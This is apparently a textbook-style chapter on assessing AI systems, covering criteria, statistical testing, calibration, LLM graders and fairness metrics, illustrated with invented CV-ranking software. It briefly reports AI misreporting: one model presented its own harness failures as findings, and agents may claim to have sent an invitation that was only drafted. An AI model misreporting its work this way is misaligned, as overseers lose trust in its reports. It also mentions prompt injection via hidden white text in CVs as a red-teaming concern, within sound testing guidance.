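A threshold also means little without a minimum number of test cases. If a program makes no mistakes in 40 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be about 7%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With no mistakes in 400 cases, the true rate is probably below 1%. If a criterion requires "no errors" but doesn't set the number of cases, a developer can improve a program's chance of passing by testing it on fewer.

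### A worked criterion for the invented software

One ethical condition for the supermarket chain was that clumsy written German should not count against applicants for jobs that involve little writing. Fairness has a high rating, so this condition needs a detailed criterion.

The software could break this condition in at least two ways. The language model that turns each CV into fixed fields might misread an awkward sentence and leave out two years of warehouse experience. The ranking model might rank well-written applications higher because it learned from the past hiring decisions of managers who liked them. The objective is that how an applicant writes has almost no effect on whether a recruiter sees her application in the top twenty.

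To test this, the supplier could take 400 past applications in fluent German that the software ranked between 11th and 20th. An application in first place could lose many points and still stay in the top twenty, so including such applications would make the result look better than it is. Language teachers then write two new versions of each application with the same facts, one in fluent German and one with mistakes that learners typically make. The supplier needs the fluent version for comparison because any rewording might shift the score a little.

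The criterion could then read: *The clumsy versions drop out of the top twenty at most 3 percentage points more often than the fluent versions, with the margin of error included.*

Suppose 14 of the fluent versions and 22 of the clumsy ones drop out. The difference is 8 in 400, or 2 percentage points. If no application dropped out in both versions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true difference could be almost 5 points. The software has therefore not met the criterion, even though the measured difference is within the limit. This doesn't prove that the software treats people unfairly, and the supplier can test more applications or improve the software and try again.

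No calculation produces the 3-point threshold. It means that up to 30 of every 1,000 applicants with clumsy German in those ranks could lose their place because of how they write. The chain, rather than the supplier's engineers, should decide that this is tolerable and sign the decision, after talking to the works council and the job-centre advisers who raised the problem.

### Starting from values

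The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, published a more general method in 2020. It is known as VCIO, after its four levels:

- Values are general concerns that should guide people's actions, such as transparency.
- Criteria define what it means to fulfil or violate a value.
- Indicators are signs that show whether a criterion is met, since it usually can't be observed directly.
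- Observables are the things that an assessor can actually see or measure.

"Criterion" has a more abstract meaning here than in the rest of this subject. The 3-point rule for clumsy German would be an indicator and the observable it has to reach.

In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) turned the method into a published specification, VDE SPEC 90012. They quote the group's view that nobody can logically deduce a lower level from the one above it. People have to make new ethical decisions at every step, with technical advice. This is probably the most useful idea in the method, because an engineer who picks an indicator for fairness is also deciding what fairness means for this product, even if the task looks purely technical.

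The specification covers five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator is a question, and its possible answers form a scale from A to G. One question under transparency is whether the origin of the data is documented. The best answer requires structured datasheets that detail who collected the data, how they did it and how they handled the data afterwards. The lower answers are, in descending order, datasheets with gaps, information without datasheets, only general remarks, and "no".

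Grades make products easy to compare, but a good grade for documentation does not show that the data is good. A company with flawless records of a badly biased dataset would earn an A on this question. The specification also sets no minimum grades and does not account for how risky a product is. Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave it to companies, users and governments to decide which grades they require.

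The fairness section also has tables on working conditions in the supply chain and on ecological sustainability. An assessor who used only Fraunhofer's six areas could easily overlook the people who label training data for low pay. But a single fairness grade that combines their working conditions with discrimination against users would be hard to interpret.

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (*Implementing AI ethics*, 2025) find the method practical but see a gap between values and criteria. They argue that a value describes what is good, and that developers also need principles for how to act. They add principles as a fifth level and try the result on a robot that investigates radiological hazards and on an application that swaps faces in pictures. They conclude that developers have to adapt the indicators to each use. A ready-made list of questions can therefore save an assessor time, but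 someone still has to check that the questions suit the application.

### Germany's standard for low-risk applications

MISSION KI, an initiative funded by the German government, combined VCIO with Fraunhofer's ratings. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports that the initiative presented a voluntary quality standard in November 2025 for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The standard isn't meant for the invented ranking software, which is high-risk, but the chain could apply it to a separate program that only removes duplicate applications.

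According to the *MISSION KI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, a company first describes the use and then rates the protection needs of that use as high, moderate or low. Reliability must always be examined, as in the Fraunhofer catalogue. For software that distributes electricity, transparency matters much more than non-discrimination, which has little relevance, because operators and regulators must be able to understand why power went where it did.

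The company then works through a VCIO catalogue and grades each observable from A to D, where D means that the requirement is not met. It combines the grades for each criterion and compares the result with the protection need. A high need requires an A. Tying grades to the protection need supplies the minimum grades that VDE SPEC 90012 left open and makes them stricter where more is at stake.

However, a company can pass by assessing itself, since an outside check is optional. The OECD describes the outcome as a plausibility check that the documented measures seem appropriate for the identified needs. The standard does not quantify the residual risk. A company that rates its needs too low can also pass with worse grades, so a customer should read the needs analysis before the result.

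There is little evidence yet on how well the standard works. In *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview published by the German internet industry association eco, the initiative's deputy project manager, Simon Boffen, said the team was testing it in real applications. The German research centre DFKI lists five fields in medicine and healthcare where a MISSION KI centre is testing its methods, including skin cancer detection and planning for ambulance services. The initiative does not appear to have published results from these pilots, and the OECD's entry lists no use cases. Software that detects skin cancer may well count as high-risk, so success there would show little about the simpler products MISSION KI wrote the standard for. A useful pilot would have two teams assess the same product separately and report how often their grades agreed.

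### Starting from the AI Act

A provider that must comply with the AI Act may prefer to start from the Act's articles so that it doesn't miss any. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's demands on high-risk systems down into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 activities that an assessor can carry out. Seven of the requirements are those of the EU's expert group, used here as headings for legal duties. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

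Each activity is either a control, which checks procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which checks how the system behaves. It targets one or more of the data, the model, the processes and the final product. For example, checking that a person can take over from the system at any time is a control aimed at the processes and the final product, while checking whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy is a test of the model.

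Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary, but their tables contain 53 controls and only 13 tests. Some of the tests only check whether somebody else has tested. For example, the test for fairness in algorithms is to verify that the developer applies fairness metrics across protected groups. Read literally, this test would let a developer pass by calculating the metrics, even if the results were very bad. The mapping is a good list of subjects for the assessor to cover, but the assessor still has to supply the measures and thresholds.

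An assessor should also compare each row with the law. Buscemi and colleagues place a check on energy use under Articles 27 and 40. Article 27 covers the fundamental rights impact assessment and Article 40 covers harmonised standards, but neither obliges the provider of a high-risk system to measure the system's energy use. Measuring it may be a good idea, but the provider should know whether the law requires it. Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as a reference to adapt, not as a definitive reading of the Act.

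They illustrate it with software that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is working on. The software watches the data traffic between a vehicle's electronic components and raises an alarm when it detects a possible cyberattack. Two rows give an idea of the results:

| Activity | Type and target | What the case records |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming: do testers attack the system to find its weaknesses? | Test; processes and final product | Testers used artificial attacks, including manipulated messages of the protocol that synchronises clocks |
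| Fail-over: do backups keep the system working if a part fails? | Control; processes and final product | The system should switch to simpler rules or human monitoring if the main model fails or becomes unsure |

The first row describes something the team did and the second describes something it ought to do, and the case mixes the two throughout. It doesn't report how many attacks the software detected or how many it would have to detect to pass, and it has no row for societal and environmental well-being. The case shows that people can fill in the mapping for a real industrial system, but not that Scania's software complies with the AI Act or that another team would have filled in the rows the same way.

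The invented supplier could reasonably use the methods together. The mapping would help it find legal duties it had overlooked, and the damage ratings would help it decide where to focus most of its effort. VCIO would be most useful in a meeting with the works council, because it shows which ethical decision each indicator is based on. The mapping would not have produced the condition about clumsy German, which is not in the Act.

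### When the criterion is met but the value is missed

An application can meet all its criteria and still fail the condition they were meant to check. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Nobody can directly observe a teacher's effectiveness or an offender's risk of reoffending, so developers measure something else and assume that it is close enough. For example, they may use arrests in place of crimes, although the police do not catch everyone and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from mismatches between what developers mean to measure and what they actually measure.

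In the row for fairness in data in the Scania case, Buscemi and colleagues record that the team balanced the attack data so that the results would be representative. This is sensible, but it concerns types of cyberattack, not the treatment of people. Someone who saw only that the row was completed could easily conclude that the team had checked whether the application treats people fairly. It would have been clearer to write that fairness hardly matters for this application.

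The criterion for clumsy German has the same weakness. The language teachers change the wording but keep the facts identical. Real applicants who struggle with German may also write shorter CVs, leave boxes on the form empty or not mention a job because they don't know the German word for it. The software could pass the test and still put most of these people at the bottom of the list.

Poretschkin and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that something always gets lost when a developer turns a goal such as customer satisfaction into numbers. They recommend using as many different measures as possible so that nobody optimises the application for just one. This helps, but not if all the measures leave out the same thing. For example, ten statistics calculated from the teachers' rewritten applications would all leave out the empty boxes.

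An assessor can test the criterion as well as the software. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several questions that an assessor can use. One is whether the measure covers every important part of the idea, which this one doesn't because of the empty boxes. Another is whether it agrees with other ways of measuring the same thing. The chain could ask experienced warehouse managers to interview a sample of low-ranked applicants with weak German, without telling them the scores. If the managers would gladly hire many of them, the criterion has missed something. A third question is what happens once people start using the measure. A supplier that knows the test could train its software to ignore the particular mistakes that language teachers tend to invent.

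Fairness is also hard to turn into a criterion because people disagree about what it means. Some would call the software fair if it judges every applicant by the same facts. Others would say it should allow for some people having had less help with their applications. These two groups would choose different criteria, and data on construct validity would not settle which is right. The people who choose the criterion should therefore record which idea of fairness they used and why, so that others can challenge it.

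Assessors still need criteria, because without them they have only a general impression, which a supplier can't dispute and a rejected applicant can't check. But assessors should write beside each criterion what it leaves out. For the criterion on clumsy German, the note would mention short CVs and empty boxes, so the chain would know that it still has to look at those applications some other way.

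## Testing reliability, robustness and safety

Once the criteria and thresholds are set, a tester can run the application and count its failures. The count can still be misleading if the test cases are too few, too clean or too different from those the application will handle in use.

### Test data that resemble real use

Poretschkin and colleagues use the term application domain for the inputs an application should process correctly, and want the developer to describe it before choosing test data. For a machine that sorts apples, a tester can try every combination of colour, variety and size under real conditions. Most applications have too many possible inputs for this, so the tester has to draw a sample.

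For the invented software that ranks applicants for a supermarket chain, the best source of test data is the chain's own recent applications, drawn at random from a full year. A sample from January would miss the school leavers who apply in summer. The tester should use the files as they arrived, including photographs of printed CVs and sideways scans. The sample must not overlap with the training data. Someone who applied to three branches may appear in both sets with nearly the same CV, and the test would then partly measure what the model has memorised.

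The tester also needs correct answers to compare with the software's output. Two clerks could each read the CVs and note every applicant's highest qualification, and a third person could settle their disagreements. If the agreed answers were still wrong in 1% of cases, even perfect software would seem to misread 1% of the qualifications, so the tester could hardly show an error rate below 1%.

Poretschkin and colleagues require tests of the whole application as well as the AI component. In the invented example, a test of the language model alone could find that it reads complete CVs perfectly, but would miss the problem if the chain's recruitment system passed on only the first two pages.

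### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the invented software must misread the highest qualification in fewer than 1% of applications, and it makes no mistakes in the test. This result could be due to luck. If the software misreads a share *p* of all applications, the chance that it reads *n* of them correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the error rate at which a test without mistakes would have only a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 applications without a mistake, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000, below about 0.3%.

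To show a rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 applications without a mistake, and more if the software makes any:

| Misread qualifications in the test | Applications needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The smallest test takes little work, but good software can easily fail it. If the software misreads one qualification in 1,000 on average, it has a 74% chance of getting through 299 applications without a mistake and a 97% chance of making no more than two mistakes in 628.

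The tester has to choose the number of applications in advance. If the tester instead starts with 299 and extends the test to 473 after one mistake, then to 628 after a second, software that misreads exactly 1% of qualifications, and so should fail, would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the right population. If 299 applicants all used the template from the same job-centre course, the tester would learn little from their CVs about how the software handles other layouts. An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 3% of applicants have certificates from outside the EU, and the software misreads a fifth of those certificates but nothing else. Its overall error rate is 0.6%, so it meets the criterion. A random sample of 299 applications would contain about nine of these certificates, far too few for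 a separate finding. To show an error rate below 1% for them, the tester would have to collect at least 299 such certificates.

### Disturbed and manipulated inputs

An application is robust if it still works when its inputs are slightly wrong, for example because of a dirty lens or a typing error. The developer has to decide how much disturbance the application should tolerate, and the tester then increases the disturbance step by step to see whether the application tolerates that much.

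For the invented software, the tester could take 300 CVs that the software reads correctly and make several versions of each: a blurred scan, a photograph taken at an angle, a two-column layout and a text with typing errors. The tester should report the point at which performance breaks down. "Reads scans reliably down to 150 dots per inch" is more useful to the chain than "robust to poor scans", because the chain can set its upload form to reject scans below that resolution.

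Developers often train models on disturbed data to make them more robust. A test that uses the same disturbances can then overstate how robust the model is. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an image model trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees, which may do well on a test with the same rotations but fail at 45 degrees. The tester should therefore include disturbances that the developer did not use in training.

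Testing for deliberate manipulation requires red teaming, because the rule of three applies only to inputs that arrive by chance. An applicant who hides instructions in white text can try several wordings at home, pick one that works and post it on a forum. Ten thousand honest applications without a failure are no evidence that such an attack would fail. Testers can't try every attack, so their report should state which attacks they tried, how long they spent and how much they knew about the system. Finding no successful attack in an afternoon with the public upload form is much weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in a month with access to the prompts.

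Some attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a large change in the output. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that these examples usually reveal weaknesses that matter even when nobody is attacking.

### Inputs outside the intended range

There are also inputs that an application should not process at all. If someone speaks to a voice assistant in a language it doesn't support, the assistant should not interpret the sounds as an order for a product. Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to list such inputs, build a way to detect them and assign a response to each.

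In the invented example, the test inputs could include an empty file, a covering letter without a CV, a CV in Turkish and an application for an apprenticeship, which is one of the excluded uses. A sensible response is to pass the file to a recruiter without a score. The tester also has to check how the recruitment system handles the file, because it might treat a missing score as zero and put the applicant at the bottom of the list.

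The detector may let unsuitable files through or stop ordinary ones, so the criterion needs a limit for each mistake. If it sends a third of ordinary CVs to recruiters for checking, the recruiters will probably start clicking through the warnings without reading them.

Nobody can list every strange input in advance. To test whether a detector recognises unfamiliar data, Poretschkin and colleagues suggest removing one kind of data, retraining the model on the rest and testing it on what was removed. For example, the supplier could leave out all applications from delivery drivers and check whether the retrained copy flags them. This gives some evidence about the detection method, although drivers' CVs are still much closer to the training data than a restaurant menu uploaded by mistake.

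### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Many models attach a confidence to each output. If this confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual accuracy, the application can accept high-confidence outputs and send the others to a person. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, neural networks are often badly calibrated and may assign high confidence even to outputs that are plainly wrong.

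Suppose an early version of the invented software reads 1,000 qualifications and states how sure it is of each:

| Average stated confidence | Qualifications | Read correctly | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 | 99% |
| 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. Here the gaps are 0, 10 and 20 percentage points, so the result is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.5 points. The average is small because most CVs are easy, but on the difficult ones, where a recruiter would most need a warning, the software's confidence is much higher than its accuracy.

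Even this imperfect confidence is useful. If a clerk checks the 200 less certain readings and corrects every mistake, she removes 55 of the 63 errors. Developers can also adjust the stated confidence with a simple formula fitted to known cases. They then need to test the result on fresh data, just as they need to test a model on data it was not trained on.

### Failures too rare for testing

The rule of three also shows where testing stops being practical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. Drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25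 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Any death would lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A company with thousands of cars can collect the miles much faster, but it will probably change the software several times on the way, and someone then has to justify counting the old miles towards the new version. The test also exposes the public to the risk it is supposed to measure.

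Engineers therefore combine testing with designs that make a failure less likely or less harmful. One such design is redundancy, the use of two or more components for the same job. If a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. About 3,000 trials without a miss would support the figure for each system, whereas testing the combined figure directly would take about three million. But the misses may well be related. If the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Evidence that the systems fail independently is therefore as important as evidence about each one.

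Another design is a safe fallback, such as a car that pulls over when its sensors disagree. The tester should trigger the fallback on purpose. For the invented software, the tester could switch off the language model during a working day and check that recruiters still receive all the job applications, in order of arrival. Not every AI application has a harmless way to stop. For example, a hospital alarm that switches itself off can be dangerous if the nurses have come to rely on it.

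Restricting the conditions in which a system operates also helps, because it leaves fewer situations to test. For example, a company might allow its self-driving cars only on mapped city streets, at low speed and never in snow. But the cars then have to recognise when it starts snowing, so the tester has to check that too.

### How results change with the setting

Hospitals in the United States have repeatedly found that an AI application's results depend on where they use it. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

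Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external studies in which the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

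One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can look accurate by predicting what the doctor has just noticed.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust with their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It did better than the old version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, so Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right this time. But local differences remained. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37, so Michigan would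 miss more cases if it copied Emory's threshold. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model catches about 42% of cases. Excluding them may be reasonable for judging the model, but a hospital deciding how far to rely on the model also needs the lower figure.

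Similarly, the general-purpose model with the best overall benchmark score may not be the best for a particular job. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164, but lost to it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A buyer who chose a programming assistant by overall score alone would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

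Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and grades the results as it would an employee's. The two best models averaged 65%, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this score does not mean that 65% of a task is finished and usable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models, which someone without research experience might have believed.

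*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's own work in November 2026. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports 11 tasks in the October round. Because the set of tasks is small and comes entirely from one research organisation, the result is a poor guide to how well either top model would read supermarket CVs. The invented supplier would have to test both models on its own applications.

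Even accurate software may not improve the work it is meant to support, as the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts showed. The most direct test is to compare people who work with the application and people who work without it. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated the risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the mammograms with the highest risk went to two radiologists.

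Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Because a screening method could find more cancers simply by picking up harmless ones, the researchers also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that, in Sweden, the method works at least as well as having two radiologists read each mammogram. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would need to check how much of the benefit applies there.

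### Testing generative applications

Generative applications, which write text or produce images, are harder to test because there are many acceptable answers to the same question. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body owned by a government agency, ran a pilot in 2025 to find out how testers deal with this. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist firms tested 17 applications, nearly all of them already in use. The testers drew on four kinds of test data:

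| Test data | How it works | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standard questions with known answers or fixed rules for grading | Checking a public health chatbot for unsafe content |
| Data for the specific use | Past records, or realistic cases made for this application | Past patient records for a hospital's report summaries |
| Simulation | Large numbers of unusual but honest requests | Questions from invented travellers for an airport chatbot |
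| Red teaming | Attempts to make the application misbehave | Trying to get a manufacturer's chatbot to reveal trade secrets |

Benchmarks were useful for general risks such as offensive content, but they could not show whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. In 13 of the 17 cases, finding or creating suitable test data was a major difficulty. Language models can help by writing test questions, as they did for one firm's chatbot on road safety, but someone who knows the field still has to check that real users would ask those questions.

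Most testers used a few hundred cases. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure show a failure rate below about 1%, which may be enough for an internal helpdesk but not for advice on medicines. Catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that the co-founder of one testing firm gives in a guest contribution to the report. With 10,000 prompts, a tester would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

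A generative application may also give different answers to the same question. If it gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Asking ten times reduces this to about 11%. But asking 30 questions ten times each still covers only 30 situations, so the 300 answers are not independent trials.

The testers also found it useful to check the application's intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up examinations. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final text with an expert's version. It then checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the same recommendation under the medical guideline, which works like a decision tree. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can see which step failed. Ordinary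 programs could do both extra checks, so the testers didn't have to rely on another language model to evaluate the results. The invented supplier could do the same by checking the fields that its language model fills in before checking any ranking.

The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to test an agent's intermediate steps. An agent may report that it has sent an invitation when it has only saved a draft, so a tester has to check the outbox. Only three of the pilot's applications used agents.

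The pilot is better evidence about testing methods than about how many of the applications worked well, because the foundation deliberately did not ask for the test results. The work continues in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025 according to the OECD's entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### Using language models as graders

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most of the pilot's testers had a language model grade at least some of them. The grader receives the question, the answer and instructions on what counts as good. These instructions can easily be ambiguous. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether a summary sticks to its source. Faithfulness may mean that the source supports everything in the summary, or only that nothing in the summary contradicts the source. If a medical report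 doesn't mention smoking and the summary calls the patient a smoker, the summary fails under the first meaning and passes under the second.

A grader may also weigh all facts equally. But a colonoscopy summary that gets the number of polyps wrong can be useless, however accurate the rest is. The hospital's doctors have to tell the tester this, because a standard measure of summary quality does not account for it.

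AI models used as graders have biases. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the graders they tested also tended to favour longer answers and were influenced by the order of the answers. In a guest contribution to the AI Verify Foundation's report, Leigh Bates of the consultancy PwC warns that a grader may also favour answers from its own model or model family, although PwC had not observed this in its own assessments. As a precaution, a tester should avoid using the same model, or a close relative, to produce and grade the answers.

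Even a fairly good grader can distort an error rate. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the grader rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It will reject 18 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, 67 in all. The application will appear to fail 6.7% of the time, although the true rate is 2%.

To correct for this, a person can read all 67 rejected answers and a random sample of the accepted ones. If she reads 300 accepted answers and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate among the accepted answers. She should not see the grader's verdicts while she reads, since they could influence her own. The tester has to repeat this check after changing the grader's instructions or model version, because either change can alter the measured error rate even when the application stays the same.

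## Testing for unfair treatment

A tester can use several measures of whether an application, such as the supermarket chain's hypothetical ranking software, treats different groups equally. These measures may give opposite results for the same software.

### What the common measures compare

Most of the measures start from four counts, which the tester makes separately for each group. In the invented example, the tester treats a score of 70 or more as a recommendation and asks experienced managers, who don't see the scores, which applicants are suitable. True positives (TP) are suitable applicants the software recommends, and false negatives (FN) are suitable applicants it doesn't recommend. False positives (FP) are unsuitable applicants it recommends, and true negatives (TN) are unsuitable applicants it doesn't recommend.

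| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group, divided by the same figure for the other group | Does the software recommend both groups equally often? |
| Equal error rates | Miss rate FN / (TP + FN) and false-positive rate FP / (FP + TN), each the same in both groups | Do equally suitable people face the same risk of a mistake? |
| Equal predictive value | TP / (TP + FP), the same in both groups | Does a recommendation mean the same for both groups? |
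| Individual fairness | Difference in scores ≤ κ × difference between the applicants | Do similar people get similar scores? |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Selection rates are also the easiest measure to check, because nobody has to decide who is suitable. Error rates and predictive value depend on someone making that decision, and are only as reliable as the decision itself, which may reflect the managers' prejudices.

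### How certain a difference is

Suppose the invented software recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester divides it by its standard error, using the selection rate of 17.5% for all 2,000 applicants:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.9

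If the software treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one test in 300. With 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.9, and chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one test in three.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 0.91 in the large test and from about 0.41 to 1.38 in the small one. The small test is therefore compatible with software that recommends women less than half as often as men, or with software that favours women. If a supplier tests 200 people and reports "no significant difference", that is weak evidence that the software treats women and men equally.

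The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. The same software rejects 80% of the men and 85% of the women, a ratio of 0.94, which looks harmless. The criterion should specify in advance that the tester compares recommendation rates.

An overall ratio near 1 can hide large differences, for example if the software favours men for the warehouse and women for the tills. The tester should therefore look at each type of job and at combined groups such as older women. But 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the tester should recheck any suspicious result on new applications.

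Rankings need a further check. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that harder-to-predict groups tend to get less extreme scores, so they are likely to be under-represented when someone picks from the top of the list. In the invented example, the software might score applicants with foreign certificates between 60 and 80, and everyone else between 30 and 95. Many applicants with foreign certificates would pass 70, yet few or none might reach the top twenty that the recruiter sees first.

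### Comparing similar people

Equal averages are no comfort to a woman whom the software ranks below a man with the same experience. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. The usual formula is

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ κ × D(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two applicants, f(x) and f(x′) are their scores, D is how much the applicants differ for the purposes of the job, and d is how far apart their scores are. The constant κ limits how far apart the scores may be for each unit of D. If the chain counts one year of warehouse experience as a difference of 1 and sets κ at 5, two applicants who differ only by that year may score at most 5 points apart.

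*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) points out that the hard part is choosing D. Somebody has to decide whether a year in a Syrian warehouse equals a year in a German one, and the formula only checks whether the software follows that decision. Dwork and colleagues also prove that individual fairness guarantees equal selection rates only when the two groups are already similar enough on the chosen measure.

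A more practical test compares each applicant with a counterfactual version of the same applicant, which *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) also counts as individual fairness. For the invented software, the tester could take 400 CVs, change every direct sign of gender, such as "Anna" to "Thomas", and compare each CV's scores before and after. Because nothing else changes, this can reveal a small effect that would not show up in a comparison of real men and women.

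A CV with only the name changed still contains clues to gender, such as a career break or a women's football club. If the scores don't change, the tester has shown only that the software ignores names, and still has to compare the results for real groups of applicants.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

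Chouldechova shows that both sides' figures were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When these rates differ between groups, a program with equal predictive values cannot also have both equal false-positive rates and equal miss rates, unless it makes no mistakes.

For the proof, let N be the number of applicants in a group, p the share of them who are suitable, PPV the predictive value, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false-positive rate.

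1. The software recommends TP = p × N × (1 − FNR) suitable applicants.
2. Because PPV = TP / (TP + FP), it also recommends FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV unsuitable ones.
3. Dividing FP by the number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − p) × N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

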